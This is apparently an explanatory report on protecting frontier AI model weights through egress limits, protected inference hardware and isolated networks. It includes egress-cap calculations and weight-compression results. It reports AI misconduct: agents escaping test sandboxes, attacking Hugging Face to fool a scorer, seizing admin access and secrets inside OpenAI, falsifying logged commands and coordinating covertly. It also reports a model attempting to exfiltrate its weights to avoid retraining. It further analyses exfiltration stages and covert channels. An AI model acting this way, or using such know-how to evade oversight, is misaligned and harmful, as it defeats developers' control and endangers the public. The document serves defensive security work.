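# Keeping frontier AI model weights from leaving: egress limits, protected inference hardware and isolated networks

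## What model weights are, and three proposals to keep them from leaving

The weights of an AI model, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. The weights and the model's architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine, are enough to run the model. During training, the developer's computers feed the model text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights in small steps towards values that produce better outputs. During inference, the weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to turn a prompt into an answer, one word or part of a word at a time. Both training and inference run on accelerators, specialised chips that are usually graphics processing units (GPUs).

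Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models, the most capable of their time, to themselves. Users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts and receive answers, while the weights stay on servers the company owns or rents. The company can then control how the model is used by refusing requests, watching for misuse and closing accounts, but only as long as nobody else has a copy of the weights.

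Three proposals are meant to keep the file where it is. An egress limit caps the rate or total amount of data that can leave the systems holding the weights. Protected inference hardware runs the model without revealing the weights, even to the people who operate the machine. An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to any outside network.

### The size of the file and the places it sits

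The size is a multiplication: the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. Take a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each:

2 × 10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 2 × 10^12 bytes = 2 terabytes = 1.6 × 10^13 bits

The calculations below use this model. Its developer stores each parameter in one byte, but other sizes are common. At two bytes per parameter, the model would fill 4 terabytes. At four bits, or half a byte, it would fill 1 terabyte and still perform decently, according to RAND (2024), the American research organisation whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* is the source of the three proposals. A thief may therefore need to copy less data than the developer's file contains. RAND advises anyone setting a limit to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file in memory, which for this model means 200 gigabytes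 or less.

The size of model weights protects them against some kinds of theft. Nobody can memorise 2 terabytes or read them out over the phone. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason, and adds that a file so large is harder to move out covertly. Research ideas are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away, whereas weights are a single digital object. But size is an obstacle only once the fast routes out are closed, because 2 terabytes fit on a pocket-sized portable drive, and an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second moves them in about 27 minutes.

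The file also sits in more than one place. The main copy is on storage servers, usually with backups, and training produces a series of saved versions. To run the model, the developer loads the weights into the accelerators' memory. If each accelerator has 200 gigabytes, one running copy of the example fills at least ten of them, and a popular service runs many such copies. A developer that rents computing from a cloud partner has copies in that partner's buildings, and a customer that runs the model on its own premises holds another. Encryption can cover the copies in storage and in transit, but an accelerator has to compute with the unencrypted numbers, so the copy in use is the hardest to hide. An attacker needs only the least protected copy, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways to get at the weights.

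### Why a developer cannot recall a copy

Stolen weights, unlike stolen passwords, cannot be made useless by changing the originals. Copying leaves the original weights untouched, so the developer may not notice the theft. Once someone else has a copy, the developer has no technical means of deleting it, disabling it or stopping further copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in early 2024.

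Someone who has the weights needs little else to use the model. RAND names two other requirements, the architecture and the computing power for inference. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because many engineers must know it and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief avoids paying for training, which cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to figures RAND reports.

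Someone who obtains the weights file can get around the developer's safeguards. Filters on prompts and answers run on the developer's servers, so they are not part of the file. The model's trained refusals are, but the holder can remove them by altering the weights. Openly published models already have this problem. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos describes the safeguards of such models as "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

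### Theft and self-exfiltration

Theft means a person, such as an outside hacker, a spy or an employee with a grudge, takes the weights. Self-exfiltration means the model copies its own weights somewhere its developer does not control. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and its classes of attacker range from hobbyists to states but do not include the model itself.

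Unlike a thief, who has to break software, deceive staff or enter the building to reach the weights, a model already runs on the machines whose memory holds them. If it works as an agent, running code and using other programs for its user, it may also have valid credentials. Background checks and guards at the gate do not stop it. Models have also shown skill at intrusion. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, though breaking into another company's servers is different from copying out their own weights.

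But in both cases, some 2 terabytes of weights, or a usable fraction of them, must finally cross the boundary between the developer's systems and the outside world. An egress limit counts the bytes that cross, whoever sends them. An isolated network has no cable to the outside for a hacker or a model to use. A device with no function for outputting weights will not output them to an administrator or to a program that the model wrote. One of RAND's tests closely resembles self-exfiltration. Security staff place software inside the protected area, and the software tries to replicate itself and contact a machine on the internet. Lisa Thiergart leads the Security Level 5 Task Force, named after the highest of RAND's security levels. In the Foresight Institute's profile *Lisa Thiergart*, she gives both purposes for its work: keeping unsafe models from hostile states and groups, and containing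 the risk of losing control of AI in order to buy time for research.

The overlap is incomplete. A person can carry a drive out of the building, which a model can do only with a person's help. A model writes the answers that leave the building all day with the developer's approval, and it could in principle hide data in their wording or timing, which engineers call a covert channel. A designer thinking only of thieves may treat those answers as harmless.

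### RAND's catalogue of attacks

For the 2024 report, a team led by Sella Nevo interviewed 32 experts, including 6 government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The team collected 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Many are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software, guessing passwords and finding misconfigured servers. Others are espionage methods, such as wiretapping, picking up electromagnetic signals that leak from equipment, tampering with a supplier's products, extortion and armed break-ins. RAND included a method if it found evidence that the method had been used, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched that it had been used in cases that never became public.

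The experts then estimated how likely each kind of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only ordinary security. They put the chance that a single bribery operation succeeds at 60 to 80 per cent for the most capable criminal groups and above 80 per cent for the best-resourced state operations. These are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers, but even if the true chances are much lower, a company cannot rely on the loyalty of every employee. That is the main argument for barriers at the boundary, because a cap on outgoing data still applies after an employee has been bribed.

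Such barriers do not stop every method on the list. Two of the 38, model extraction and distillation, do not require moving the file. In distillation, an attacker trains another model on the first model's answers until the new model has similar abilities. An army that seizes the data centre also does not need to send anything out of it.

### Five levels and five environments

RAND turned this analysis into five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level also includes every control from the levels below it.

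| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access control, access logs, encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals who spend moderate effort or pick targets by opportunity | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; strong encryption; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | A few central copies; staff work through restricted software, under a software cap on output, or on an isolated network |
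| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Egress limits enforced in hardware; confidential computing when available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or devices modelled on hardware security modules |

RAND defines each of the first four levels as a system that can "likely" stop its attackers, but its wording for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops them.

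At SL4, the egress limit covers every continuous connection out of the protected area, and hardware enforces it, for instance through low-capacity cables. RAND suggests a yearly total of 5 per cent of the weights' size, and says more research is needed to set the figure more accurately. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, an average of about 25 kilobits per second, which is slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. At SL3, a comparable cap of 1 per cent a year is one of several options for staff who want to run their own code on the weights, and software may enforce it.

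The completely isolated network of SL5 also has a cap. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave it each month across all routes, including drives and paper, and several people must review and approve whatever leaves. The cap allows 600 gigabytes a year, which is six times the SL4 allowance for the example and enough to take out all 2 terabytes in 40 months. SL5 is stricter because the network has no outside connection and people review what leaves, not because of the cap. A system that kept the cap but let the review become a formality would lose most of the protection.

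The other route to SL5 is modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key on request but never releases it. The organisations that verify the identity of websites protect their most important keys in a similar way, and they still serve the whole internet. RAND proposes a similar device for models, which would hold the weights, perform inference and a restricted form of further training, and have no function for outputting the weights. RAND knew of no such device. The closest technology is confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. RAND places it at SL4. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the versions for GPUs were not ready for production.

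Which measure fits depends on what people are doing with the model, and RAND distinguishes five environments:

- training;
- research on trained models;
- internal deployment, for the company's own staff;
- the public API;
- deployment on a customer's own premises.

Researchers are the hardest group to restrict because much of their software for debugging models or studying their inner workings reads the weights directly. RAND notes that many existing workflows would fail even SL3. Researchers don't need the internet for this work, so RAND expects training and at least part of research to move to a completely isolated network. A public API can't be isolated because customers have to reach it, so RAND expects the HSM-like devices to be used there, as well as for internal use and on customers' premises. The case for them is strongest on a customer's premises, where the developer doesn't control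 the building and the device has to protect the weights from its own host.

### From proposals to specifications

RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible." It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. The HSM-like device did not exist, and RAND thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to put every SL5 measure in place. Some of its experts thought SL3 would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND also describes a "heated debate" over egress limits. Some found them extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others found them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. Interviews cannot settle this dispute because the answer depends on how much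 data legitimate work has to send out, which a company can measure.

Several projects have since tried to turn the benchmarks into something an engineer could build from. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to reach the top level. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, who are working on a technical roadmap and a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) followed in August with a design for an SL5 facility. According to RAND, operators can build it now from proven technologies if they accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

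The companies appear to be well short of that. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the security of both companies, as saying that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3". In her view, withstanding a state such as China would require isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, and these steps could slow the companies' work on their models.

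## What a model would need in order to copy itself out

To copy itself out, a model would have to reach its weights, read them, move them off the developer's systems, store them, and run them somewhere else. A human thief has to do the same. The developer's loss happens when the weights leave its systems, even if the copy never runs.

### The five stages

When a model acts as an agent, it runs on accelerators and only produces text. A separate program, called a harness, picks out the commands in that text and runs them on another machine, usually inside a sandbox, an environment with little or no access to anything else. The sandbox normally holds no copy of the model's weights. To reach them, the agent must either break into the storage servers or the machines that perform inference, or be given access to them for its work. A developer that lets agents run training jobs may grant this access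 without thinking of it as access to the weights.

A model that reaches the machine storing its weights may still be unable to read the file. The developer may have encrypted the stored copy, and the agent's account may lack permission to open it. The model also cannot simply write out its weights, because inference uses them without putting them into the text the model processes.

The file then has to cross the boundary, whole or in pieces. An ordinary disk can hold 2 terabytes, but someone has to own the disk or the account. Running the copy takes accelerators, inference software and, if the model is to keep acting as an agent, a harness. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. Self-exfiltration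 is narrower and is complete once the weights are out.

### How many accelerators the copy needs

The bare minimum of ten 200-gigabyte accelerators leaves no room for the working data of a conversation. An experiment gives a more realistic margin. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran an open model from the Qwen family with 122 billion parameters on two H100 accelerators of 80 gigabytes each. Its weights take up about 119 gigabytes, close to one byte per parameter as in the example, so they filled 74 per cent of the memory. With the same margin, the example needs

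2,000 gigabytes ÷ 0.74 ≈ 2,700 gigabytes of accelerator memory.

| Size of the weights when running | Accelerators with 80 GB | Accelerators with 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (one byte per parameter) | 34 | 14 |
| 1 TB (half a byte per parameter) | 17 | 7 |
| 200 GB (a tenth of the file) | 4 | 2 |

The last row is a worst case. RAND's tenfold reduction applies to the amount of data an attacker has to transfer, and weights compressed for transfer may have to be decompressed before the model can run.

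Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so getting 34 means renting five servers, or 40 accelerators, with fast links between them. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. At that rate, five servers cost $100 to $160 an hour, or roughly $70,000 to $115,000 a month. A criminal group could easily afford this. An agent acting alone would have to obtain the money and find a provider willing to rent it the linked servers.

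### What self-replication tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures many of the necessary skills one at a time. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations built from simplified tasks, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20, which cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping that copy running. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to install a copy and keep their access. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed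 under real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

A score of 60 per cent on separate tasks implies a much lower success rate for the whole sequence. If an attempt had five independent steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, it would succeed about 8 per cent of the time (0.6^5). Ten independent attempts would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since one alarm can end all of them, but a model that runs many copies at once can still make many attempts.

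In May 2026, Air and colleagues, most of them at Palisade Research, tested whether an agent could break into a machine and install a working copy of a model there. They gave the agent one machine that held the model's weights and a second that ran a web application with a single, easy security flaw. The prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and install the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered a request. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. GPT-5 succeeded in none of its 47 runs. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 and refused in another 46.

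The older model, Opus 4, took full control of the target in all 36 runs but got the weights onto it in only 8, whereas Opus 4.6 did so in 35. In a separate trial, given a single prompt, a much smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The experiment is good evidence that current models can move, store and run a set of weights when there are few defences, but weak evidence that a guarded frontier model could copy itself out. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they could not reach their own, which were on their developers' servers. The experiment therefore did not test reaching and reading the weights, the two stages at which a developer's defences begin. The file was a seventeenth of the size of the example, and the network did not limit outgoing data. In some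 runs the agent downloaded Qwen's public weights from Hugging Face, which would not work for a secret model.

AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, but attempts do occur in experiments that give the model a reason. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition.

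Despite rising scores, the largest developers have given replication a smaller role in their release rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once listed it as a capability that would trigger stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint that did not require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level of safeguards. OpenAI moved it from the capabilities it tracks to those it researches, so a high score no longer holds up a release. Developers can still report on replication in the system cards they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes a case in which the model escaped a sandbox, though Air and colleagues note that no weights moved.

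### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

The best-documented escape ended in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a cybersecurity test in sandboxes without direct internet access, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. They reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and linked it to the attack the next day.

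METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to get information about the program that scored the test, in order to fool it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data did not capture all the activity.

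The agents took credentials, four private code repositories and parts of private datasets. One file they downloaded was 731 megabytes, about 1/2,700 the size of the weights in the example. OpenAI's account describes no theft of model weights, though it does not expressly rule one out. The events inside OpenAI are more relevant here than the attack on Hugging Face. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster in the company's research environment and obtained access tokens for the service that manages its secrets. OpenAI then shut down the family of internal models involved and locked down their weights. It later moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began to change the encryption keys. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also announced more isolated sandboxes and tighter control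 of access to weights.

Other cases are less severe or less fully described. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 test runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the runs. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately given these models internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything.

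None of these accounts describes a model copying out its own weights. An agent that has left its sandbox may run commands on a stranger's server, but the model issuing them still runs on the developer's accelerators, so the developer can switch it off. Programs the agent left behind may keep running, but without the model to direct them. Once the weights are on someone else's accelerators, the developer can no longer switch off the copy running there.

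### A model, an employee and an outside attacker

The first draft of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, calls models that may try to exfiltrate themselves "a distinct form of insider threat" but contains no measures specific to them. The stated reason is that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against a misaligned model, and the draft leaves the rest to later versions. The overlap is real, but a model has different strengths from both an employee and an outsider.

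| | Model working as an agent | Employee | Outside team backed by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside, usually in a sandbox | Inside, with an account and a badge | Outside |
| Permission to run code | Often, as part of its task | Depends on the job | None before a break-in |
| Numbers | Thousands of copies at once | One or a few people | About 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion, as the SL5 draft assumes |
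| Physical steps | Only through people or remote services | Can carry out a drive or connect a cable | Can send people, bribe staff or tamper with deliveries |
| Place to run the copy | Has to obtain one | Has to obtain one or find a buyer | Has its own |

OpenAI's July test launched tens of thousands of agents, far more than the thousand experts in the SL5 draft. An agent is not equivalent to one of those experts, and most of the agents never found each other. But those that did could immediately use what any one of them discovered, and METR found that some ran experiments to help the group even though this risked failing their own task. Many controls against insiders assume that an employee will hesitate to recruit a colleague, who might report the approach. That assumption may not hold for agents that run on the same model.

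A developer also has powers over a model that it doesn't have over its staff. It can record every command, read the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and stop all copies together. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of this reasoning to its training runs and tests, and building tools to halt whole classes of test at once.

A model's inability to act physically matters most on an isolated network, where even a model highly skilled with software cannot finish the third stage unless a person carries something across. An employee might do so for money, out of conviction, or unknowingly, for instance by approving a transfer that the model has labelled as test results.

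An outside helper can supply other things the model lacks. A hostile state already has accelerators and storage, so the model needs neither money nor a false identity, and the state doesn't need to break in if the model sends the weights out from inside. The two might not have to communicate openly. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to screen all data entering the protected network because it can carry attacks on the models that process it, but they consider detecting such attacks an unsolved research problem. Designers should therefore test each barrier against a model and a person working together. For example, a rule that two people must approve a transfer offers less protection if both rely on a summary the model wrote.

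### Arguments that the risk is small

One reason to doubt that a model would copy itself out is that models have shown little sign of trying to copy their own weights outside experiments designed to provoke it. The July agents had broad access and used it to pursue a test score. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and they did so to finish a task. A model could copy its weights for the same reason, for example if a task would take longer than the developer lets the model run. Air and colleagues add that developers now train models to pursue long-term goals, which theorists expect to favour self-preservation. That remains a prediction, and on present evidence spontaneous self-exfiltration is less likely than theft by people.

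*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that it is far from clear that an agent has escaped when its weights have been copied. The agent with coherent goals may consist of the weights together with memory, context or a group of sub-agents, and its goals may concern only itself and not its copies. If so, a model has less reason to copy itself, which may make attempts rarer. This doesn't reduce the harm from an attempt that succeeds, because whoever finds the file can run it.

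The need for hardware is a stronger objection. For models that need only one or two accelerators, Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is finding vulnerable servers with suitable ones. A model that needs 34 would have far fewer targets. Finding servers would be easier if the model ran in a smaller form, and unnecessary if a helper supplied the machines.

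A model may also not need to leave. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes that she expects agents to be capable of sustaining a covert deployment inside a company within about six months. If she is right, the overall danger will grow, self-exfiltration will make up a smaller share of it, and barriers around the weights will do nothing about covert deployments that stay inside the company.

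Finally, monitoring might catch an attempt. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the attack on Hugging Face, lists no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list. The July agents' behaviour weakened that argument. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, they had made the record show a different command from the one that ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but someone would still have had to act on the alert. On June 27 a monitoring tool led staff to the agents' unusual activity, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

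A theft of weights also leaves staff less time to respond than the July attack did. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An ordinary link of 10 gigabits per second can carry out the example's 2 terabytes in 27 minutes. Staff can stop the transfer only if the alarm comes while the agent is still trying to reach or read the weights, or if the link is much slower.

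## Calculating how tight an egress limit must be

How slow a link has to be depends on four quantities. The time an attacker needs to take the weights is

T = S / (k × f × B)

where S is the size of the weights in bits and B is the cap on outgoing data in bits per second. The attacker can compress the weights by a factor k before sending them, which leaves S / k bits to send. The attacker can also use only a share f of the outgoing data, so f × B bits of the stolen file leave each second. Dividing S / k by f × B gives the time in seconds.

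For the example model, S is 1.6 × 10^13 bits. An attacker who has all of a 100 Gbit/s connection and does not compress anything (k = f = 1) needs 160 seconds. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 Mbit/s, and the attacker compresses the weights fourfold and can use a tenth of the traffic, then

T = 1.6 × 10^13 / (4 × 0.1 × 10^7) = 4 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 46 days.

| Cap on outgoing data | k = 1, f = 1 | k = 4, f = 0.1 | k = 10, f = 1 |
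|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 6.7 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 67 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 46 days | 44 hours |
| 0.5 Mbit/s | 1 year | 2.5 years | 37 days |
| 25 kbit/s | 20 years | 50 years | 2 years |

The right-hand column divides the file size by ten, as RAND does. Four-bit weights would halve the file in the example. RAND also considers mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. Together these reduce the size by a factor of eight, and RAND uses ten to allow for tricks not yet discovered. The bottom row shows RAND's SL4 cap of 5 per cent of the weights a year.

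The developer knows S and chooses B. It can only estimate k and f, and both estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### The share of traffic an attacker can use

An attacker who sends the file openly can fill the whole link, so f is 1. If the cap leaves no spare capacity, this crowds out customers' answers, and staff should notice quickly. But if the service needs 6 Mbit/s and the cap is 10 Mbit/s, an attacker can use the other 4 Mbit/s without any customer losing an answer. The cap should therefore be close to what the service uses.

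If inspection at the boundary lets through only well-formed answers, the attacker has to hide the data inside them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker can hide 5 bits in each English word. An average word takes up 40 bits, so they use a ratio of about 0.1. They also assume that the attacker reads only the answers sent to accounts it controls, at most 200,000 out of 100 million daily users. In that case f is 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002, and the theft that took 46 days would take 63 years. The 46-day figure assumes a stronger attacker who can read every outgoing answer, for instance by also controlling the servers that pass answers to users.

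Ryan Greenblatt, who made the case for egress limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), expects f to be small in practice, because an attacker would have to generate a lot of fake traffic for a long time or tamper with answers to real users, who may notice that the text has become odd or worse. A developer can reduce f further by checking whether the model would have produced each answer, the approach taken in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

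The type of output a service sends matters as much as who receives it. Brown and colleagues model a theft of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. Under their assumptions, if each user receives ten pages of text a day, the theft would take 16 years uncompressed and 188 days with 32-fold compression. Adding one image per user per day shortens these times to 118 days and under 4 days. If each user also receives half an hour of audio and half an hour of video a day, they fall to 3.7 hours and 7 minutes, so an egress limit high enough for a video service gives the weights almost no protection.

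### Time for detection, or a guarantee

An egress limit that delays an attacker for 46 days protects the weights only if someone detects the theft in that time. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. They set p at 0.1 per cent, which gives a 46-day theft a 95 per cent chance of success. That chance falls to 63 per cent if p is 1 per cent, and to about 9 per cent if p is 5 per cent. Stopping nine attempts in ten therefore requires monitoring with a nearly 5 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day.

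Assuming a fixed daily chance of detection simplifies things, because an attacker who sends more per day is easier to spot. In July 2026, OpenAI detected suspicious activity 11 days after its agents had reached the internet. With a 10 Mbit/s cap, that would be soon enough under the assumptions that give an attacker 46 days to copy out the weights, but far too late under RAND's, which give 44 hours.

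An attacker detected halfway through also keeps half the file. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, but RAND's warning about mixture-of-experts models suggests otherwise, so a cautious designer should treat the theft of a quarter of the file as a loss.

A developer that wants a guarantee cannot rely on detection at all. It has to assume that the attacker controls the whole link (f = 1) for as long as the weights must stay secret. If L is that period in seconds, the cap must stay below

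B = S / (k × L).

Over a year, a 10 Mbit/s link can carry about 39 terabytes, enough for almost 20 copies of the example weights. To prevent even one uncompressed copy from leaving in that year, the cap has to be about 0.5 Mbit/s. If the weights can be compressed tenfold, it has to be about 50 kbit/s, or about 17 kbit/s to protect them for three years. L should cover as long as the weights would be dangerous if someone else had them, which may be longer than the developer sells access to the model.

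RAND's SL4 cap passes this test for two years if we apply RAND's tenfold discount. The SL5 cap of 50 gigabytes a month passes for only four months.

### One cap for every link and every copy

B in the formula is the total bandwidth of all routes out. Every running copy contains the same weights, so an attacker can take a different piece from each and put the pieces together outside. A developer that caps each of 1,000 running copies at 10 Mbit/s has allowed 10 Gbit/s in total, enough for 2 terabytes to leave in 27 minutes. The total must also include separate cables out of one building, remote administration, log files and separate data centres. RAND's SL4 cap covers the combined connections of one protected setup, but RAND allows several setups, each with its own copy. A developer with ten setups should divide the allowance by ten to get the limit for each.

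An egress limit must also cover the total output across user accounts. For researchers who want to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month per account and, as an example, at most 50 accounts. Each account could take out 12 gigabytes a year, less than 1 per cent of the example model's weights. Fifty accounts working together, or one attacker who has taken over all 50, could take 600 gigabytes a year, three times what RAND counts as the useful part. The quotas are safe only if total output also meets RAND's other condition of staying below 1 per cent of the weights a year, or 20 gigabytes for this model.

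Storage figures usually come in bytes and network figures in bits, so it is easy to confuse the two. Doing so changes T by a factor of eight. RAND also describes a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour and gives this as about 100 bits per second, but the correct rate is about 111 bytes, or 890 bits, per second.

Some transfers of the weights are legitimate, such as copying them to a new data centre. Sending all 2 terabytes at 0.5 Mbit/s would take a year, so the developer will use another route. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each such copy. Greenblatt suggests training the model in one data centre and physically carrying the weights to another for inference. Both methods bypass the egress limit, so an attacker who can get a false copy approved doesn't need to hide anything in the outgoing traffic.

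### How far an attacker can compress the weights

Developers compress weights to make inference cheaper, and they stop when the compressed model no longer runs well. A thief can compress the weights further, even if this damages the model, then send the small file and repair the damage afterwards with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested how far weights can be compressed this way.

Their method splits each layer's weights into small groups and builds a codebook, a short list of typical groups. It then replaces each group with the number of the closest codebook entry. The method compresses the difference between the real group and the entry in the same way, for one to four rounds. After decompression, the researchers trained the model further to recover its abilities. For the smaller of their two models, Qwen2-1.5B, this took 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original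 training data. They measured the model's remaining abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

The original models use 16 bits per parameter and the example uses 8, so the compression factor for the same compressed file is half as large in the example. The table lists k for the example and the resulting theft time at 10 Mbit/s with f = 0.1.

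| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score | k for the example | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | – | – |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.9 | 47 days |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 7.0 | 27 days |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 14 | 13 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | – | – |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.7 | 70 days |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.5 | 52 days |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 5.3 | 35 days |

The best result came from the small model, which lost 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. They also say the model lost no downstream performance, which is somewhat overstated because its error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69. AQLM, an established compression method, scored 50.7 on MMLU at about 2 bits and no better than guessing below that.

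The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at about 1.5 bits, and at 3 bits AQLM did just as well. Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the small model got, so the comparison doesn't show that large models resist compression. They suspect that larger models are easier to compress, because in their tests the compressed weights of larger models stayed closer to the originals. For Llama-3-70B the weights stayed very close even at 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold compression, which would give k = 80 and a theft time of just over two days in the example. But they didn't test the compressed Llama model's abilities, and closeness of the weights is only a rough guide to whether a model still works.

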